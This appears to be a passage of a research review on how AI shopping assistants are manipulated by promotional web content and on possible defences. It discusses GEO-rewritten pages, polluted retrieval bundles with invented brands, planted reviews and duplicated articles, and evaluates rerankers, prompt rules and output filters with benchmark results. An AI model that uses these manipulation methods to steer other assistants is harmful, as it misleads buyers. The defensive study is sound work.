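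A developer could use these labels to drop the top two levels, but that would also remove sales pages and any useful specifications on them. The rating depends on tone and on whether the text mentions alternatives and drawbacks, so a paid article with some polite criticism might be kept. Idahl and colleagues checked the labels against Gemini 3 Pro instead of human readers, and they haven't yet tested whether training on the filtered text improves a model.

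*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of such filters, gives examples of harm from keeping text and from removing it. A model trained on an advertisement for cannabis gummies may repeat its brand names and purchase phrases when someone asks about drugs. When a filter removes text about a medical condition, people with that condition lose health information.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that a model with a billion parameters eventually predicted text better after training on unfiltered web pages than on any of the filtered sets. Developers may also come to see filtering as unnecessary because of this result, but it is no reason to stop filtering advertisements, since a model that predicts text very well can still favour HP over Epson.

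Adding many independent product tests to the training data could be an alternative to removing promotional text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI systems affects a model's own behaviour, and found that filtering the existing text brought only marginal gains once the training data included extra positive examples. Adding text may not work as well for brands.

### Teaching a model to discount promotion

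DPO trains a model to favour the answer marked as better, whatever the reason for the mark, so it is not designed to make a model sceptical of sellers. If a judge who can't test vacuums prefers the answer that mentions 10,000 happy buyers, the model learns to give answers like that. To teach scepticism, a developer would need pairs of answers based on the same evidence, with the better answer giving less weight to a planted review in that evidence. There seems to be no published dataset of this kind for product advice.

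Some research addresses unreliable sources in general, including *ERA* (2026), on aligning models with the reliability of evidence, and *CrEst* (2025), on estimating the credibility of what a model reads. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, reports that models can easily tell which of its sources are trustworthy when they judge them one at a time. Part of the training problem may therefore be getting models to use that judgement when they combine several sources. Fluent fake reviews are harder to handle because they may look trustworthy even when judged individually.

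Another approach is to balance the brands in the training examples. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) tested this on Qwen-7B, fine-tuned on 700,000 examples to judge how relevant advertisements are. The model favoured one large retailer. Removing a random half of that retailer's examples didn't change its position relative to other retailers, but removing half of only its favourable examples, labelled "good" or "fair", lowered it.

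The retailer's score barely changed, from 59.6% to 59.7%, so its rivals' scores must have risen. This suggests that the balance of good and bad labels matters more than how often a brand appears. But the experiment used relevance labels for advertisements, not preference pairs for shopping advice.

Balancing brand names might not have prevented the shifts that Parikh found during DPO, since the preference data hardly mentioned the brands involved. A developer would also have to test the model's brand choices after each training stage. Forcing the model to recommend every brand equally often would be a mistake, because it would remove the bias but also ignore real differences in reliability.

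### Ranking pages by who can publish on them

Retrieval defences can act on a page as soon as it appears, without retraining the assistant's language model. The simplest ones use the type of website. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a source reliability score to the usual relevance score. Its test covers only cases where a page's metadata identifies it as a low-credibility type, so it would not cover a paid article on a respectable site.

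Luo and Chen tried a similar defence on FORGE, their benchmark of invented brands. They put editorial pages first, then commercial pages, then user-generated content, and kept the search engine's order within each group. They classified 63 web domains by hand and treated all the others as commercial. With three polluted pages in each bundle, the six open-weight models recommended the fake product in 42.1% of answers, down from 50.4%.

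That net change is the result of reranking removing the fake from 219 of 1,350 answers and adding it to 106 others. Reranking moved some polluted pages down but others up, and the first page influences models most. Only the three most susceptible models improved by a statistically significant amount, and they still recommended the fake in 38% to 59% of answers.

This defence may work better against amateurs than it did in the benchmark. FORGE altered the top three pages regardless of who had published them, and only about a third of those were UGC. Text from someone who can post only on forums would be easier to demote than text from a promoter who buys space on a news site, which might even move up after reranking.

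Reranking removes no pages, so it does little direct harm. But it places a careful owner's review on a forum below a magazine's sponsored list, even though owners are often the only people who know how a vacuum sounds after a year.

### Training a reranker on rewritten pages

GEO Defender, which Li and colleagues published in 2026, evaluates individual pages instead of websites. It targets pages that have been reworded to attract citations but still state the same facts. A reranker first picks five of ten retrieved pages, and the answering model then receives written guidance on how to use them.

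To train the reranker, the team took 12 questions with ten web pages each, chose one page per question and rewrote it once with each of three GEO methods, which gave 36 cases. Each case provides two preference pairs. In one, the reranker should rank the original page above its rewritten copy. In the other, it should rank a different relevant page above the same copy, which makes it harder for the reranker to succeed by learning quirks of the pairs that match an original with its copy.

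The team started from a small open reranker and trained an add-on that adjusts its scores. The scores convert to probabilities that add up to 1 across the ten pages. For each page d, the change due to training is

r(d) = log[p_new(d) / p_old(d)]

This is positive if training has moved the page up and negative if it has moved it down. The loss for a pair is

L_pair = −log σ(β[r(honest page) − r(rewritten page)])

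where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the honest page gains on the rewritten one. This is the idea behind DPO, applied to ranking pages instead of answers.

The reranker could reduce this loss by pushing one honest page far up and leaving the other behind, even if the other is more relevant. A consistency term discourages this:

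L_consistency = [r(original page) − r(other honest page)]²

If both honest pages change by the same amount, the term is zero and the odds between them stay as they were before training. The full loss weights the two kinds of pair at 1.10 and 0.90, and consistency at 0.15.

Li and colleagues tested the defence on 88 other questions with seven rewriting methods, for 616 cases per model. They used two closed models (Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) and three open ones (GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro). An attack counted as successful if the answer cited the rewritten page. With the defence, the average success rate fell from 50.32% to 6.20%.

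With the defence, the number of citations of honest pages was 94.12% of the number in answers based on the original, unaltered pages, compared with 87.80% without it. These percentages compare totals, so the share of the original citations that remained could be lower, because an answer can drop one honest page and add another. The figure with the defence exceeded 100% on Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 and averaged about 87% on the other three models.

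The team also tested each part alone on GPT-5.5.

| Defence | Answers citing the rewritten page | Honest citations relative to the unaltered pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45% | 89.66% |
| Reranker only | 10.06% | 98.79% |
| Guidance only | 10.39% | 77.99% |
| Both | 5.03% | 86.68% |

The reranker accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks and had almost no effect on honest pages. Adding the guidance halved the remaining successful attacks but also reduced citations of honest pages by 12 points. If the reranker and the guidance failed independently, only about 2.3% of attacks would get past both. More than that did, so the two evidently miss some of the same pages.

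Training included only three of the seven rewriting methods. The defence worked about as well on two of the four unseen methods, including the original GEO recipes, as on the three it was trained on, but its results on the other two were less consistent. This is encouraging after only 36 training cases, but none of the attackers adapted their text to the reranker. A perplexity filter was useless, flagging 2.4% of the rewritten pages and 4.5% of the honest ones.

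GPT-5.5 also compared the defended answers with answers based on the unaltered pages. It rated their quality almost equal on average, but judged about a quarter of the defended answers better and a quarter worse.

The fall to 6.20% may be an overcorrection. Without a defence, the rewritten page reached the top five in 345 of 616 cases, or 56%, while a page picked at random from ten would get there half the time. Rewriting therefore may not have helped much at this stage, and assistants would probably have cited many of the original pages too. Li and colleagues report no citation rate for those originals. If it was anywhere near 50%, the defence removed more than the benefit of rewriting and almost excluded pages with accurate facts. A vacuum maker that hired someone to make a specification page clearer could lose nearly all its citations, and the 94.12% figure would not reflect that loss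 because the rewritten page counts as the attack.

GEO Defender's pairs keep the facts the same and change the presentation, while FORGE's main test keeps the presentation and replaces a real brand with a fake one. A reranker that looks for signs of rewriting would find few in a genuine review with the brand name swapped, though it might catch FORGE's machine-written reviews. Checking that a brand exists would catch the invented Lange phone but not an optimized page about a real vacuum. Neither team tested its defences on the other's kind of attack.

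### Counting copies as one source

A promoter who can't make one page persuasive enough can publish it several times. One way to follow Tang and colleagues' suggestion and count a cluster of near-identical articles as one source is to give each page a weight:

weight = 1 / (number of pages in its cluster)

Suppose an assistant retrieves five copies of an article that recommends vacuum A and two independent reviews that recommend vacuum B. If every page counts equally, A wins five to two. If the five copies are weighted to count as one source in total, B wins two to one.

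The result depends on finding all the copies. If the promoter rewords two of the five, software that matches text may group only the other three. A then appears to have three sources and wins again. The software can also merge reviews that should count separately. If both reviewers quote the same laboratory report and the software treats them as one source, A and B tie at one each, even though two people tested B.

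Repetition affects what language models recommend. In FORGE's tests on electronics and appliances, the six open-weight models recommended the fake product in an average of 13% of answers when only the first page was polluted, and in 50% when five pages were. Perfectly clustering five copies into one might therefore prevent up to three quarters of the fake recommendations. But FORGE's polluted pages were different articles that shared only a brand name, so matching text would not have grouped them. An assistant would need other signs of coordination, such as accounts that keep promoting the same clients. No study appears to have measured how clustering changes an assistant's recommendations.

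Developers already remove duplicates from training data, mostly to avoid training repeatedly on the same text. In the data for *Yuan 1.0*, reviewers found duplicates among 12.6% of the advertisements and 2.4% of the high-quality articles, so removing duplicates removes a larger share of the advertisements but leaves most of them in place. It doesn't remove planted comments, because each one appears under a different article. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, just as many pages with planted text remained.

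### Telling the model how to read

Developers can still influence how the model uses a page after it has been included in the evidence. GEO Defender does this by adding a list of written rules to the prompt. A language model drafts and revises the rules by comparing answers that avoided a page rewritten to manipulate the model with answers that cited it or made too little use of honest pages. Some rules describe signs of manipulation, while others protect honest pages or keep enough evidence for a good answer. The answering model then treats each page as normal evidence, as a fallback or as unusable.

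With the reranker in place, these rules kept attack success between 4% and 9% even when they were developed on one model and applied to another. A short fixed warning about manipulated sources lowered the average success rate only from 50.32% to 46.98%. On GPT-5.5 the warning lowered it more, from 45.45% to 36.36%, but honest citations also fell from 89.66% to 71.67%.

FORGE's skepticism prompt appeared to make the models easier to fool overall. Luo and Chen told the models to be skeptical of unfamiliar brands that lacked enough support from several independent sources, and to give those brands less weight or leave them out. Across all 12 models, the fooled rate rose by 10.5 points, but it rose by 24 points on the closed models and fell by about 3 on the open-weight ones.

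| Model | Fooled rate without the prompt | Fooled rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |
| Average of six open-weight models | 52% | 49% |

Luo and Chen's explanation is that the instruction draws attention to the fake brand. When someone asks for a phone, a model normally relies on brands it knows and passes over the unfamiliar name. A model told to examine unfamiliar brands looks at the evidence for the fake one, which is a real phone's good reviews. This would explain why the prompt did the most harm on phones and computers, where the rate rose by 32 points.

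The wording of the instruction may also have helped the fake brand. It told the models to look for support from several sources, and the fake brand had three favourable pages, more than many real brands had. A model that followed the instruction literally could have treated those pages as enough support.

The measurement may also be flawed, because FORGE counts any answer that contains the fake brand's name as a recommendation. A model told to leave out doubtful brands may explain that it left out the Lange phone, and that warning would be counted too. Luo and Chen largely ruled this out for the main test, but they report no such check for answers given under the skepticism prompt. Miscounted warnings would fit the largest increases, which came where models had seldom mentioned the fake brand before. The prompt's real harm could be much smaller than 10.5 points, and the prompt might even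 help.

None of these explanations accounts for skincare, where the prompt lowered the open-weight models' fooled rate by 28 points. Counting only products in the recommended list would at least show whether the prompt backfired.

### Removing products from the finished answer

The last chance to reduce the effect is to delete brands from the answer after the model has written it. Luo and Chen tested two filters that do this. One, the prior filter, keeps a brand only if the same model also names it when it has no web pages to read. On the six open-weight models, this filter removed the fake brand in 95% of cases, but it also removed 68% of the real brands the models had recommended.

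The agreement filter keeps a brand only if it appears on enough of the ten retrieved pages. The table shows the average results for all 12 models.

| Pages required | Fakes removed | Real brands removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The jump between three and four pages results from the test's design, because the fake brand was on exactly three pages. A promoter who polluted a fourth page would get past the stricter filter. Even when the filter requires only three pages, it removes about half of the real recommendations, because many good products appear on only one or two.

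The prior filter's removal of real brands is also partly due to the test. Luo and Chen compared each answer with one list of five brands from the model's memory, so a well-known brand in sixth place would count as unknown. A longer list would keep more real brands, but it would also make a chance match with a fake brand more likely, though probably not by much.

Even with a longer list, the prior filter would turn learned brand preference into a strict rule. A new vacuum maker could win every independent test and still be left out of answers until a later model had learned its name. An assistant could apply the same check less strictly by running another search whenever it finds an unfamiliar brand, then telling the buyer how little independent evidence it found instead of removing the product without explanation.
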